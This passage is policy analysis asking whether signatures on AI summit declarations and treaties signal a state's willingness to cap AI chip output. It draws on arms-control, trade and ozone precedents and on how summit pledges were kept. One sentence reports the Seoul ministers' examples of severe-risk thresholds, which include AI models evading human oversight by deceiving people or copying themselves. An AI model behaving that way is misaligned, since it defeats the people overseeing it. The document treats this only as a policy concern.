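Guzman and Meyer also argue that states choose soft law to limit the damage when someone breaks an agreement. Breaking a treaty damages a state's reputation more and provokes harsher retaliation than breaking a non-binding pledge. The threat of these losses deters some breaches, but when a breach happens anyway, the losses are mostly waste, because the offender's damaged reputation does not compensate the victim and retaliation harms both sides.

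In an invented example, a breach costs the parties 10 between them. Reputational damage and retaliation then destroy another 2 if the text is non-binding, or 12 if it is a treaty. The parties expect a 30 percent chance of a breach without a treaty and a 20 percent chance with one. Their expected losses are:

non-binding text: 0.3 × (10 + 2) = 3.6

treaty: 0.2 × (10 + 12) = 4.4

The states do better with the non-binding text. If a treaty cut the chance of a breach to 10 percent, its expected loss would fall to 2.2 and they would prefer it.

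States that choose a non-binding text for this reason expect breaches that a treaty would not prevent. That should make a receiver less confident that they would keep to a chip cap, although any one of them may be worried about its partners' conduct rather than its own. But the argument applies only to texts that a state can break, so it might explain a non-binding pledge to limit production but hardly explains the New Delhi declaration.

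States sometimes keep to demanding limits without a legal obligation. President Jimmy Carter signed the SALT II treaty on long-range nuclear weapons in 1979 but gave up on ratification after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Ronald Reagan's administration also declined to ratify it, but Reagan announced that the United States would observe the limits as long as the Soviet Union did. Guzman and Meyer note that both sides did so for several years. The United States deliberately exceeded one of the limits in 1986. Negotiators had written SALT II as a treaty, with exact numbers that each side could check by satellite, so reciprocity could largely substitute for legal obligation. The summit declarations contain no numerical limits that states could agree to observe as long as others did.

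### Avoiding a vote at home

A government may also choose a non-binding text because its legislature would reject a treaty. Bradley and colleagues document a decline in binding agreements in the United States. Bill Clinton's administration sent the Senate about 23 treaties a year, George W. Bush's about 12, and Barack Obama's about five. Donald Trump's first administration sent five in three and a half years. Binding agreements that do not need a two-thirds vote in the Senate also became rarer, falling from an average of 257 a year under Clinton to 148 under Obama.

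Non-binding agreements became more common over the same period, but the government kept no central record of them. Bradley and colleagues therefore built two databases from public documents and from freedom of information requests to more than 20 federal agencies. Together they contain more than 3,000 agreements. Presidents can make non-binding agreements on almost any subject without asking Congress, and until September 2023 they had no general duty to report them. The law that introduced this duty covers only some agreements, and Hathaway notes exceptions for the armed forces and intelligence agencies.

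The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran shows how the difficulty of ratifying treaties can lead a state to choose a non-binding text. When asked in Congress why the administration had not submitted the deal as a treaty, Secretary of State John Kerry replied, "Because you can't pass a treaty anymore." The United States considered the deal non-binding despite its substantial commitments, while Iran insisted that it was binding.

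Non-binding form is therefore poor evidence of what a president wants, since even a president who wanted binding limits on AI might settle for a declaration. It is better evidence of what the country as a whole could accept. A chip cap would require domestic legislation, so a president could not bypass Congress in the same way. For the purposes of a treaty, a state is unwilling if its president wants the cap but cannot get the law passed.

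This explanation should apply less to countries where the government normally controls a majority in parliament. But Bradley and colleagues also surveyed experts and officials in more than a dozen countries, and many reported a similar shift toward non-binding agreements, so the difficulty of winning a two-thirds Senate vote cannot be the only cause. Hathaway's slides suggest more generally that the harder it is to make a binding agreement, the stronger the incentive to avoid one. Ratification therefore reveals more where it is difficult. If the United States ratified a chip cap, at least 67 senators would normally have had to support it, and a later president would know that it had support from both parties.

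### Soft law as a way to resist binding law

All of these explanations treat a non-binding text as a substitute for a treaty or a step toward one. Shaffer and Pollack suggest that governments sometimes also promote soft law to weaken binding rules they dislike. They expect this mainly where powerful states disagree about policy, and their main example is the long dispute between the United States and the European Union over genetically modified foods.

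Powerful states disagree about AI too. A government that opposes regulation could cite the New Delhi declaration as proof that the world had already agreed on an alternative to a treaty. If it signed for that reason, a receiver should think it less willing to accept a cap. No direct evidence shows that any signatory had this motive, and the EU, which has the most extensive binding rules on AI, also signed. But a receiver should consider the possibility when a government that has argued against binding rules endorses a text in favor of voluntary ones.

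### Why a binding text may also prove little

In *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?* (1996), George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom gave reasons to doubt that a treaty reveals much more about a government's commitment than a non-binding text does. They were answering scholars such as Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes, who had observed that states keep most of their treaty obligations without much threat of punishment. The Chayeses attributed most breaches to unclear rules or weak administrative capacity, which suggested that states needed help more than penalties.

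Downs, Rocke and Barsoom replied that states may comply so readily because most treaties require little of them. The temptation to cheat grows with a treaty's depth, meaning how far it requires states to depart from what they would otherwise do. Suppose a government gains 1 for every unit of computing power its firms produce above a cap, and incurs a penalty of 5 for a breach. If the cap is 2 units below what the firms want to produce, cheating would gain the government only 2, so it complies. If the cap is 20 units below, cheating would gain it 20, so it complies only if the penalty is larger than 20. Perfect compliance with the shallow cap would therefore not be evidence that the government would comply with the deep one.

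Evidence from air pollution also suggests that weakly enforced agreements can look more effective than they are. *The relative effectiveness of overlapping international institutions* compares the UN's Sofia Protocol on nitrogen oxides, a treaty with little enforcement, with an enforceable EU directive. Based on changes in emissions in countries that were and were not subject to each, it finds that the directive reduced emissions more, and that the protocol's apparent success came from countries that were also subject to the directive.

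### Do treaties constrain states or screen them?

When members of a treaty behave differently from other states, the treaty may not have changed their behavior. It may only have attracted states that would have complied anyway.

The best-known dispute over screening concerns Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's founding agreement. Countries that accept it promise not to restrict payments for ordinary international transactions, such as imports, without the Fund's approval. Members could delay accepting it and keep existing restrictions in the meantime, so researchers can compare countries that had accepted it with those that had not. Beth Simmons found in *International Law and State Behavior* (2000) that countries that had accepted the article were less likely to impose restrictions, and concluded that the legal commitment influenced their behavior.

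Jana von Stein challenged this in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (2005). Suppose 95 percent of the countries that accept Article VIII keep payments free, compared with 60 percent of the others. The 35-point gap could come entirely from differences that existed before anyone signed, such as stronger reserves or a greater commitment to open markets. In 1960 the IMF had advised countries to remove their restrictions, as far as possible, before accepting the article. When von Stein used a statistical model that accounted for unobserved influences on joining, the legal commitment seemed to have little effect of its own.

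Simmons and Daniel Hopkins replied the same year in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*. They argued that a treaty can both screen and constrain, because governments that expect a commitment to restrict them have a reason to stay out. They also objected to the statistical assumptions in von Stein's model. When they matched countries that had accepted Article VIII with similar countries that had not, those that had accepted it still imposed fewer restrictions. But matching can only make countries similar in ways that researchers have measured, so part of von Stein's objection still holds if governments joined because of a political commitment that no data set records.

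Screening helps a receiver identify willing states. If only countries that intended to keep payments free accepted Article VIII, then acceptance was a good guide to their later conduct, whether or not the treaty changed it. The dispute matters more for whether a chip cap would work. Almost no government would keep its chipmakers' output below demand without a treaty, so a deep cap would attract hardly any states that would have complied anyway, and it would have to constrain its members. Simmons and Hopkins's findings offer some hope that a legal commitment can do this, but Article VIII is a much easier test because free payments are often in a country's own interest.

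### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The Council of Europe's convention is binding in form and uses the phrase "Each Party shall" throughout most of it, but it is shallow for many of the states that have signed it. Under the text in the European Commission's *Annexes to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025), parties must apply the convention's rules to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For all other companies, each party can either apply the same rules or take "other appropriate measures". The convention does not cover national defense or most research on systems not yet in use, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security.

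The article of the convention closest to a prohibition requires each party only to "assess the need for a moratorium or ban" on uses that the party itself considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Parties settle disputes by negotiation or another peaceful method they choose, and any party can leave within about four months of giving notice. The convention does not limit chip production.

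The EU will have to change very little. Its AI Act, a detailed law on AI systems, entered into force five weeks before the EU signed the convention. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025) states that the act already covers the convention's principles and obligations "to a large extent", and names it as the main means of implementing them. The convention could still make it somewhat harder for the EU to repeal the act, though the short notice period for withdrawal weakens this effect. A country without an AI law would have more to do, since it would need independent oversight and remedies for people whose rights an AI system had violated.

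Even a shallow treaty takes a long time to approve. The European Parliament's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records that the EU signed the convention in September 2024, but that the Parliament did not consent until 11 March 2026. The EU ratified it on 15 May, 20 months after signing, according to the Council of Europe (2026). By contrast, EU member governments approved the Paris statement in a vote that lasted less than two days.

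As of late October 2026, 20 states and the EU had signed the convention but only the EU had ratified it, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states, which the EU is not. If four more ratifications that met this requirement arrived in December 2026, the convention would enter into force in April 2027. The United States signed under President Joe Biden, but his successor's officials have rejected global governance of AI, so the signature is a poor guide to current American policy.

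For now, only Council of Europe members, the EU and the 11 other states that helped draft the convention can sign it. China, South Korea and Taiwan were not among them, so their absence does not mean they refused to sign. The Netherlands has not signed separately, but agreements that the EU concludes also bind its member states.

### Japan's position

Japan is the only Asian chipmaking power to have signed the Council of Europe's binding convention on AI. It joined the negotiations as an observer in 2022, according to the Japanese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' Japanese-language summary of the convention, *人工知能と人権、民主主義及び法の支配に関する欧州評議会枠組条約（仮称）* (2025). It signed on 11 February 2025 at a Council of Europe ceremony during the Paris summit, where it also endorsed a non-binding text on AI.

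Only five of the 11 outside states that helped draft the convention had signed it by October 2026: Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay. Because more than half had not signed, Japan's signature is more informative than its endorsement of the New Delhi declaration. The signature suggests that Japan does not object in principle to binding rules on AI.

Japan has not ratified the convention, however, and the Dutch Treaty Database lists no Japanese declaration on how it would treat private companies. Japan can wait until ratification to make one. Norway declared when it signed that it would apply the convention's rules to companies, while Ukraine chose the looser option of "other appropriate measures". Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs described both options in April 2025 without indicating which Japan preferred.

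If Japan eventually chooses to apply the rules to companies, it would be taking a small step toward accepting binding limits on its own industry, though a chip cap would go much further. Japanese suppliers of silicon wafers and chipmaking equipment would not lose any orders because of the convention, whichever option their government chose.

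## From endorsing principles to accepting limits on chip production

Anyone who takes a signature like Japan's as a sign that a government might accept a cap on AI chip output is relying on three premises:

1. A government that signs believes that advanced AI poses a serious risk.
2. A government that believes this will bear costs to reduce the risk.
3. A cap on chip output is a cost of the kind it would bear.

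A signature is direct evidence only that a country takes AI risk seriously. To conclude that this concern would lead it to accept a cap on chip production, an observer must also believe that the country would bear large costs to reduce the risk, and that a cap would be among them. In a hypothetical example, an observer sees a 60 percent chance that South Korea takes the risk seriously, a 50 percent chance that it would then bear large costs, and a 20 percent chance that these would include a cap. The product is a 6 percent chance that concern about AI would lead South Korea to accept a cap. If a signature raises the first figure to 70 percent, the result rises only to 7 percent.

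### Belief in the risk

A government can sign a declaration without believing the risk is serious, for instance to please the host. This objection is hard to answer for the New Delhi declaration, which never mentions safety. It is weaker for the Bletchley declaration, whose signatories acknowledged that AI could do catastrophic harm. Some also spent money on the problem afterward. Japan opened an AI safety institute in February 2024 and South Korea opened one that November, which a government unconcerned about AI would have had less reason to do. But a government may think a catastrophe is possible and still consider it very unlikely, or expect safety testing to prevent it.

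Taiwan has not endorsed any of the summit declarations, so an observer has to judge from its other conduct whether it would accept limits on chip production. In June 2025 Taiwan's government began requiring its companies to get a license before exporting certain technology to Huawei and SMIC, two Chinese chip firms. This suggests that Taiwan will restrict who can buy from its industry for security reasons, but not that it would restrict how much the industry makes.

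The industry is growing fast. On the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, said the company was building 13 advanced factories in Taiwan and would invest another $100 billion in Arizona. These plans are not government policy, but the more factories TSMC builds, the more capacity a production cap would leave idle, and the harder it would be for Taiwan's government to accept one.

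### Willingness to bear a cost

Even a government convinced of the risk from AI may want others to pay for reducing it. Suppose ten governments could each restrain their chip industries at a cost of 10, and each one's restraint would reduce the risk by an amount worth 4 to each of the ten. A government that acted alone would pay 10 and gain 4. If all ten acted, each would pay 10 and gain 40, leaving it 30 better off. But a government that let the other nine act without it would gain 36 and pay nothing.

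A treaty can address this problem by making each government's restraint depend on that of the others. In the example, a penalty above 6 for cheating would make complying the better choice. The second premise is therefore more plausible in a weaker form: a government that believes in the risk will bear costs if others do too and if someone can punish cheating. Summit declarations don't make restraint conditional on that of others or provide a way to punish cheating.

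Some evidence suggests that governments accept intrusive obligations when they fear a technology enough. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, cites the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose members accepted international inspections that they might otherwise have considered too costly or a threat to their sovereignty. Finke attributes their acceptance to a strong belief that nuclear war would be unacceptable, and assumes that the parties to an AI agreement would see AI similarly.

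Finke gives two reasons for this assumption. Leading figures in AI from the United States and China have signed a statement comparing the risks, and governments willing to negotiate a limit would probably share their view. However, the signatories were not acting for their governments. The second reason applies only to governments willing to negotiate a limit, and observers of the summits want to find out whether a government is willing. The nuclear case is also easier in that inspections do not require a country to shrink a profitable industry.

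### The choice of a production cap

A government that accepts economic costs for safety still has less expensive options than a cap on chip production. It can fund research, test models or regulate the companies that develop them. Even Finke's proposal would limit the computing power that anyone may use to train an AI system, rather than chip production, so chipmakers could still sell processors for running finished models. The largest AI-related companies in the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan make hardware, so rules for AI developers would place most of the burden on firms in other countries.

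The main reply is that chips are easier to control than software. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, observes that many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies. By comparison, each nuclear-related good under export controls has 6 to 59 manufacturers. If governments could not verify how their rivals trained AI models, they might trust only a limit enforced by counting chips at the factory.

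That would make a cap more practical, but it would not reduce the losses of the countries that make the chips. A cap would also provide only part of the safety they wanted. Finke points out that AI would continue to improve under a limit on computing power, because developers would find better training data and more efficient algorithms. For chipmaking countries, the third premise is therefore the weakest of the three.

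### What a 20 percent cut would cost

Nvidia reported revenue of $107.6 billion from its data center business for the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. This is a fairly good measure of its AI revenue, although it includes networking equipment. Suppose a cap forced the company to sell 20 percent less and prices stayed the same. The loss would be:

$107.6 billion × 0.2 = $21.5 billion a quarter, or about $86 billion a year

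Signing a declaration costs very little by comparison. If 20 officials each spent a month on the text, at $20,000 per official, and travel cost $100,000, the total would be $500,000. Nvidia's loss in one quarter would be about 43,000 times as large.

Nvidia would bear that loss, while the US government would lose only the tax on the lost profit. The company's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of making its products, was 74.8 percent, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). At that margin, losing $21.5 billion in revenue would reduce profit by about $16.1 billion. The federal tax on that profit, at the standard corporate rate of 21 percent, would be about $3.4 billion a quarter. This is still nearly 7,000 times the assumed cost of signing, and it excludes any effect on jobs, investment and share prices.

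The loss to Taiwan is harder to estimate. TSMC's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $46.7 billion, 68 percent of it from high-performance computing (郑 2026, *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*, in the Chinese business outlet Yicai). A 20 percent cut in that category would cost TSMC about $6.4 billion a quarter. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC ups revenue guidance and capex buoyed by multiyear AI megatrend* notes that the category covers everything from personal computers to AI processors, so this figure is probably too high for AI chips alone.

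These estimates all assume constant prices, but a cap would make chips scarcer and therefore more expensive. If output fell by 20 percent and prices rose by 25 percent, revenue would stay the same (0.8 × 1.25 = 1), and profits would rise because the firm would spend less on production. A price increase of that size is conceivable in the current shortage. SK Hynix, the South Korean memory maker, told investors in October that customers wanted more than twice as much as it could supply (董, 2026, *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会*). Its third-quarter operating profit was already 80 percent of its revenue (Nam, 2026, *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil*).

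A cap might therefore cost chipmakers little at first, while AI developers and cloud companies would bear most of the cost. Chipmakers would lose more if demand kept growing. Nvidia's data center revenue more than doubled in the year to October 2026. If uncapped output doubled in the following year, a ceiling set 20 percent below today's output would be 60 percent below what factories would otherwise make.

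Existing contracts are another obstacle. SK Hynix's long-term agreements with 14 major customers cover more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028. If the South Korean government accepted a cap on memory production, it would have to decide which of these orders the company could leave unfilled and who would compensate the customers.

### Why concentrated losses meet more resistance

The economist Mancur Olson explained in the 1960s why small groups with a lot at stake often defeat much larger groups whose members each have little at stake. Suppose a cap would cost three firms $10 billion each and spare 100 million people harm worth $500 each. The cap would bring $50 billion in benefits and $30 billion in losses. But each firm would save $10 billion by defeating it, while each citizen would gain only $500 from it and has little hope of affecting the outcome. If the government instead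 spread the $30 billion loss over the same 100 million people as a tax of $300 each, few of them would find it worthwhile to organize against the tax.

Large chipmakers also already have lobbyists and can tell politicians which factories would lose orders. The people who would benefit from a cap are harder to mobilize, because nobody can say whom a prevented disaster would have harmed. Many also live abroad and cannot vote in the chipmaking country.

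Governments sometimes impose costs on powerful industries. In the three cases below, they accepted industrial limits after another state threatened them, after an ally pressed them, or once the limits became affordable.

### The 1986 semiconductor agreement

Japanese firms increased their share of the market for DRAM, the most common type of memory chip, from under 30 percent in 1978 to about 75 percent in 1986. American manufacturers accused them of dumping, or selling below cost, and complained that Japan's market was closed to foreigners. The two governments signed an agreement on 2 September 1986, according to the American notification in GATT's *Japan US Semiconductor Agreement* (1986). Japan agreed to prevent dumping and to help foreign firms sell more chips in Japan. Irwin (1996) writes in *The U.S.-Japan Semiconductor Trade Conflict* that Japan gave in to avoid antidumping duties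 and possible trade sanctions.

The governments soon disagreed about what Japan had promised on foreign sales. In a secret side letter, *The U.S.-Japan Agreement of 1986 on Semiconductor Products, Side Letter* (1986), Japan recognized the American industry's "expectation" that foreign firms would win slightly more than 20 percent of the Japanese market within five years. Japan said it considered this achievable and would welcome it, but added that the outcome depended on competition and on the efforts of sellers, buyers and both governments.

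Some American supporters of the agreement treated the 20 percent figure as a guarantee. The Heritage Foundation's *Let the U.S.-Japan Semiconductor Agreement Expire* argued that the agreement contained no such guarantee. At talks in June 1988, Japan's industry association refused even to accept market share as the measure of access, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Microchip Talks Generate Heat but Little Else*. When the governments renewed the agreement in 1991, they called the target "neither a guarantee, a ceiling, nor a floor".

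Despite the vague wording, the United States punished Japan in April 1987 by imposing tariffs of 100 percent on Japanese goods worth $300 million. Kunkel, in *Semiconductor agreement*, calls these the first such American sanctions on Japan since the Second World War. Reagan, in *Statement on the Japan-United States Semiconductor Trade Agreement*, justified the tariffs by saying that Japanese firms were still dumping chips in other countries and that American firms were selling no more in Japan than before. He later lifted some of the tariffs after finding that the dumping had stopped.

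A powerful state can therefore punish another for breaking an ambiguous promise if it cares enough about the result. In this case, an American industry had lobbied for the agreement and was tracking its own sales. No comparable group loses money when a government ignores a summit declaration on AI.

The agreement also led Japan to try something close to a chip cap. Its Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) told firms to reduce output so that export prices would rise. MITI had no legal power to compel them and at first had trouble getting them to obey. According to Irwin, some reports indicated that the ministry was secretly pleased with the American tariffs, because Japanese firms could now see that they should follow its instructions. A government that signed a chip cap without first passing a law to enforce it could also have trouble getting firms to comply.

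Once firms did cut output, producers benefited. Japanese firms reportedly earned $1.2 billion in 1988 from one generation of memory chips alone. High prices also encouraged South Korean firms, which the agreement did not cover, to enter the market sooner. A chip cap that left out a capable producer would probably have both effects.

American computer makers, who had to pay more for memory, did not oppose the agreement at first. But in 1989 IBM, Hewlett-Packard, Tandem and others founded a group to fight the pricing rules, and the two governments dropped those rules in 1991. The computer makers could organize quickly because there were few of them and each was losing a lot of money. The main buyers of AI chips today are also a few very large companies, and they would have similar reasons to fight a cap.

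Japan's acceptance shows mainly that it feared American sanctions more than the agreement itself. A government that saw no merit in the limits would have given in to the same threat, so Japan's consent was poor evidence of what it would accept without one. But reluctant states can still deliver results. Foreign firms' share of the Japanese market reached 20.2 percent at the end of 1992, which Irwin attributes mostly to MITI's pressure on Japanese buyers and American firms' greater presence in Japan.

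### Dutch and Japanese controls on chipmaking tools

In October 2022 the United States restricted China's access to advanced chips and the machines that make them. It then pressed the Netherlands and Japan to adopt similar rules, since Chinese factories could otherwise have bought equipment from ASML or Japanese suppliers such as Tokyo Electron. Japan began requiring licenses for exports of 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment in July 2023. The Netherlands followed in September with controls on some of ASML's deep ultraviolet lithography machines. It had been withholding permission to ship ASML's newer extreme ultraviolet machines to China since 2019.

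The Dutch government has since widened its controls, adding two older lithography models in September 2024 and more measuring and inspection equipment in April 2025. Neither country's rules name China as their target, but they mainly restrict sales to Chinese customers.

These controls are binding industrial limits that both governments accepted publicly, giving up sales and risking Chinese retaliation. They are therefore much stronger signals than a signature on a summit declaration.

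However, export controls do not limit how many machines a firm may make. When the Dutch government refuses a license for China, ASML can try to sell the machine to a factory in Taiwan, South Korea or the United States. Its total sales rose from €27.6 billion in 2023 to €28.3 billion in 2024, the first full year of the new controls. China's share even increased, from about 26 to 36 percent, as Chinese firms bought the equipment they could still get. Under a cap on total output, producers could not make up for lost sales by turning to other customers.

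American pressure makes it harder to tell how willingly the Dutch and Japanese governments restricted exports. The United States can apply its own export rules to foreign machines that contain American technology. In December 2024, it exempted the Netherlands and Japan from new rules of this kind because they already had comparable controls. Adopting their own controls gave the two governments more say over which exports to allow, so even a government that doubted the policy might have preferred this to leaving the decisions to Washington.

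The controls suggest that both countries will restrict their firms when a close ally asks and the purpose is to slow a rival. But under a chip cap, the Netherlands would have to limit sales even to friendly countries, and China would have to be a partner in the agreement. A government that adopted export controls to keep its allies ahead of China might oppose a cap for the same reason.

The controls do make a cap easier to administer. Dutch and Japanese officials now have technical definitions of sensitive equipment, staff who review licenses and experience with firms that dispute their decisions. Either government could use all of these if it later joined a cap, so it has already done part of the preparation.

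### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limited production itself. Its parties agreed to freeze and then roughly halve their output and use of chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, which destroy the ozone layer. Manufacturers used these chemicals in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1990 the parties decided to phase out the main CFCs by 2000, and in 1992 developed countries brought their deadline forward to 1996. Finke reports that no state has withdrawn from the protocol.

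Three conditions made these limits easier to accept. First, substitutes could be developed fairly soon, although few were ready in 1987. In 1986, DuPont, the American company that produced the most CFCs, had said it could develop some within about five years if regulation created a market for them. Second, trade rules gave countries a reason to join, because parties stopped importing CFCs from countries that had not. Third, DuPont supported an international limit. CFCs brought in only about 2 percent of its revenue, and a global agreement would bind its competitors and create demand for the more expensive substitutes it hoped to sell.

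From 1990, the parties also paid for developing countries to convert their factories. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, after the parties had agreed to create a fund for this. Such compensation makes consent harder to interpret, because a state that joins after others have promised to pay may have been willing all along or may have joined for the money.

The table compares conditions for CFCs with those for AI chips today.

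| | CFCs | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Substitutes | Producers expected to have them within years | Any chip that offered the same computing power would raise the same concern |
| Trade rules | Parties stopped buying from countries outside the agreement | Parties could withhold machines, memory and orders, but have not agreed to |
| Producers | The largest one supported a global limit | The leading firms are expanding |
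| Importance to the largest firm | About 2 percent of DuPont's revenue | About 93 percent of Nvidia's revenue comes from data centers |
| Compensation | A fund for developing countries | None |

Trade rules are probably the easiest of these conditions to reproduce. Belfield proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement" under which only countries that met international safeguards could import the most advanced chips. This would restrict who could buy chips rather than how many could be made, but the parties to a production cap could use the same incentive. Taiwan already makes these chips, so access to them would not tempt it, but access to Dutch lithography machines and South Korean memory might, because TSMC and its customers need both.

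Of the three cases, the Montreal Protocol is the most encouraging for supporters of a chip cap, since many governments accepted deep cuts in production and kept to them. But those cuts were fairly cheap to accept. American government analysts had estimated that the benefits, mainly fewer cases of skin cancer, would far exceed the cost of replacing CFCs. There is no widely accepted estimate of this kind for AI chips, because experts disagree about both the size of the risk and how much a cap would reduce it.

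### What a binding text would have to contain

A treaty on chip output would have to define the chips, set a ceiling and national shares, provide a means of checking them, and specify how long the limit lasted and who could change it. Finke looked at how eight earlier agreements or pairs of agreements, including treaties on nuclear weapons, warships and the ozone layer, handled duration and changes. None set conditions for ending the whole treaty once it had succeeded. They mainly specified how a dissatisfied member could leave.

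Finke considers this a gap, because governments may refuse to sign a limit on AI if they cannot see how it would end. The paper assumes an agreement between China and the members of NATO, the Western military alliance, and recommends these terms:

- The limit lasts five years. During that time a new organization proposes the conditions under which the parties could relax it.
- The conditions must deal with AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic effects on society.
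- The parties have to approve the conditions. If they cannot agree after five years, they may extend the agreement by two years or end it.
- A member can withdraw on four months' notice if extraordinary events justify it.

Several of these terms would have to change for a chip cap. The parties would need to include South Korea, Japan and Taiwan, which do not belong to NATO. Finke chose a four-month notice period because a developer has completed a large data center in about that time. If a country outside the agreement obtained enough chips and began building one, members could leave before it overtook them. A country outside a chip cap would need much longer to catch up, because developing a new chipmaking technology and bringing it to high-volume production takes more than five years, according to Wei.

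However, a member that had only been holding back production at an existing factory could increase it within months of leaving, so the others would probably want more than four months' notice.

The five-year term would also create a problem. Finke warns that AI developers who expected the limit to expire could spend the intervening years preparing to expand. Chipmakers could do the same by building factories they did not yet need, then produce far more when the cap ended than before it began. To prevent this, the parties might have to limit new factories as well as output, which would make the agreement deeper and harder to accept.

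Finke assumes that members would have no technical means of shutting down one another's AI systems, and that they would comply mainly out of concern for their reputations. Damage to a member's reputation may be too weak a penalty for breaking a chip cap, given the sums involved. Members could also threaten to cut off trade with violators, despite the cost to their own firms.

Negotiations over these terms would reveal more about a government than its signature on a declaration. A government willing to accept limits might still ask for a larger national share, a higher ceiling or an earlier review, since each would protect its industry within the agreement, but it would have less reason to refuse inspections.

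## Whether pledges made at AI summits have been kept

No government has yet had to accept or refuse a chip cap, but governments and companies have had up to three years to keep the smaller promises they made at AI summits. If they often broke promises that were easy to keep, there would be less reason to trust them to keep a harder one.

Most of what governments endorsed at the summits is too vague for outsiders to check. Almost all the exceptions come from Bletchley and Seoul, where governments said they would meet again, support a scientific report on AI risks, create and connect safety institutes, and propose thresholds for severe risk.

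The summits have continued, though less often. In 2024 Belfield expected one every six to twelve months. The gaps between summits so far have been about seven, nine and twelve months, and the Geneva summit will come 16 months after New Delhi.

### The Seoul promise on severe risk

In May 2024, ministers at the Seoul summit acknowledged their role in identifying thresholds at which the risks of frontier AI would be "severe without appropriate mitigations". Their examples included models that could help non-state groups obtain chemical or biological weapons, or that could evade human oversight by deceiving people or copying themselves. The ministers aimed to develop proposals before the Paris summit, less than nine months away.

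The ministers did not deliver the thresholds, which appear in neither the Paris statement nor the New Delhi declaration. The deadline made this failure easy to see, though the ministers could reply that they had only stated an ambition. No government seems to have faced consequences for it, as one would expect when a pledge is technical and nobody gave anything in return.

The failure doesn't prove that the ministers were insincere. The United States changed governments three weeks before the Paris summit, France had chosen a broader agenda, and experts still disagree about how to measure dangerous capabilities. Governments have found it easier to set thresholds for the amount of computation used to train a model. Belfield explains that they use this as a proxy for capability because developers often discover what a model can do only after training it. The usual threshold was 10²⁶ operations,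 while the EU's AI Act uses 10²⁵. These thresholds determine which models need extra scrutiny, but don't define when a risk becomes severe.

California came closer to what the ministers had described. In September 2025, 16 months after the Seoul summit, it adopted a law that defines a catastrophic risk partly by whether a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The ministers therefore probably found it harder to agree on a definition than to write one.

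### Safety institutes

Governments did better on safety institutes, which the leaders at Seoul had supported without setting a deadline or a budget.

| Country | Start | Funding, form and later changes |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | November 2023 | Grew out of a taskforce with £100 million; renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025 |
| United States | Early 2024 | Congress allowed up to $10 million that year; renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025 |
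| Japan | February 2024 | Part of an existing government technology agency |
| Singapore | May 2024 | The government gave the role to an existing university center |
| South Korea | November 2024 | Part of a state electronics research institute |
| Canada | November 2024 | C$50 million, budgeted in April 2024 |
| France | January 2025 | Coordinates existing agencies |
| Australia | Announced November 2025 | Came 18 months after the Seoul declaration |

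Most of the early institutes cannot be credited to the Seoul declaration, because Britain, the United States and Japan already had theirs and Canada had budgeted for one a month earlier. The British taskforce received its money before the Bletchley summit. South Korea and Australia are better examples of governments that followed through, although South Korea, as host, had its own prestige at stake. Taiwan opened a center for evaluating AI products in December 2023 without having signed a summit declaration.

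Governments can therefore keep most of their pledges even when the pledges have little effect on what they do. Suppose 20 governments promise to open an institute, 12 of them had already decided to, and 15 eventually do. Three quarters have kept the promise, but if all 12 would have opened one anyway, the promise led to at most three of the institutes.

The institutes also formed an international network, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024 and has run joint tests of AI models. Belfield had listed Germany and Italy among the network's founders two months earlier, but neither was a separate member at the launch. In December 2025 the members dropped "safety" from the network's name and renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

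The British and American institutes continued to test models under their new names. The current American administration has kept its institute while rejecting global governance of AI, so keeping one open is weak evidence that a government would accept a limit on its industry. Institutes also cost little compared with the industry's revenue. Nvidia's data center business takes in $10 million about every 12 minutes at its latest reported rate.

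### The scientific report

At Bletchley, governments backed a report on the state of the science, and the British government commissioned the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to lead it. An interim version appeared in May 2024, the first full report in January 2025 and a second in February 2026, each shortly before a summit. This is the clearest case of governments keeping a summit promise on time.

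This pledge was also easy to keep, because experts wrote the report and governments that supported it did not have to accept any policy. Even so, the United States declined to back the 2026 edition after supporting the first. Observers can learn more from this refusal, and from those in Paris, than from the other governments' support.

### What companies promised at Seoul

AI companies made more specific promises than governments. At the Seoul summit, 16 of them signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. They promised that before the Paris summit they would publish frameworks for managing severe risks. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they would set themselves.

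METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted 12 published frameworks in March 2025, a month after the deadline, and still listed 12 that December. Mistral of France and Zhipu of China were among the signatories missing from the list. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published theirs before the Seoul summit, so only nine of the other 17 signatories, or 53 percent, published one afterward. Some of those nine may have been planning to publish anyway. Elon Musk's xAI met the deadline with a draft and promised a final version within three months, but took six months to publish it.

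The 12 published frameworks also scored poorly when Lily Stelling, Malcolm Murray and colleagues assessed them in 2025 against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. Few companies had given a numerical limit on the risk they would tolerate, or said exactly what would make them pause development.

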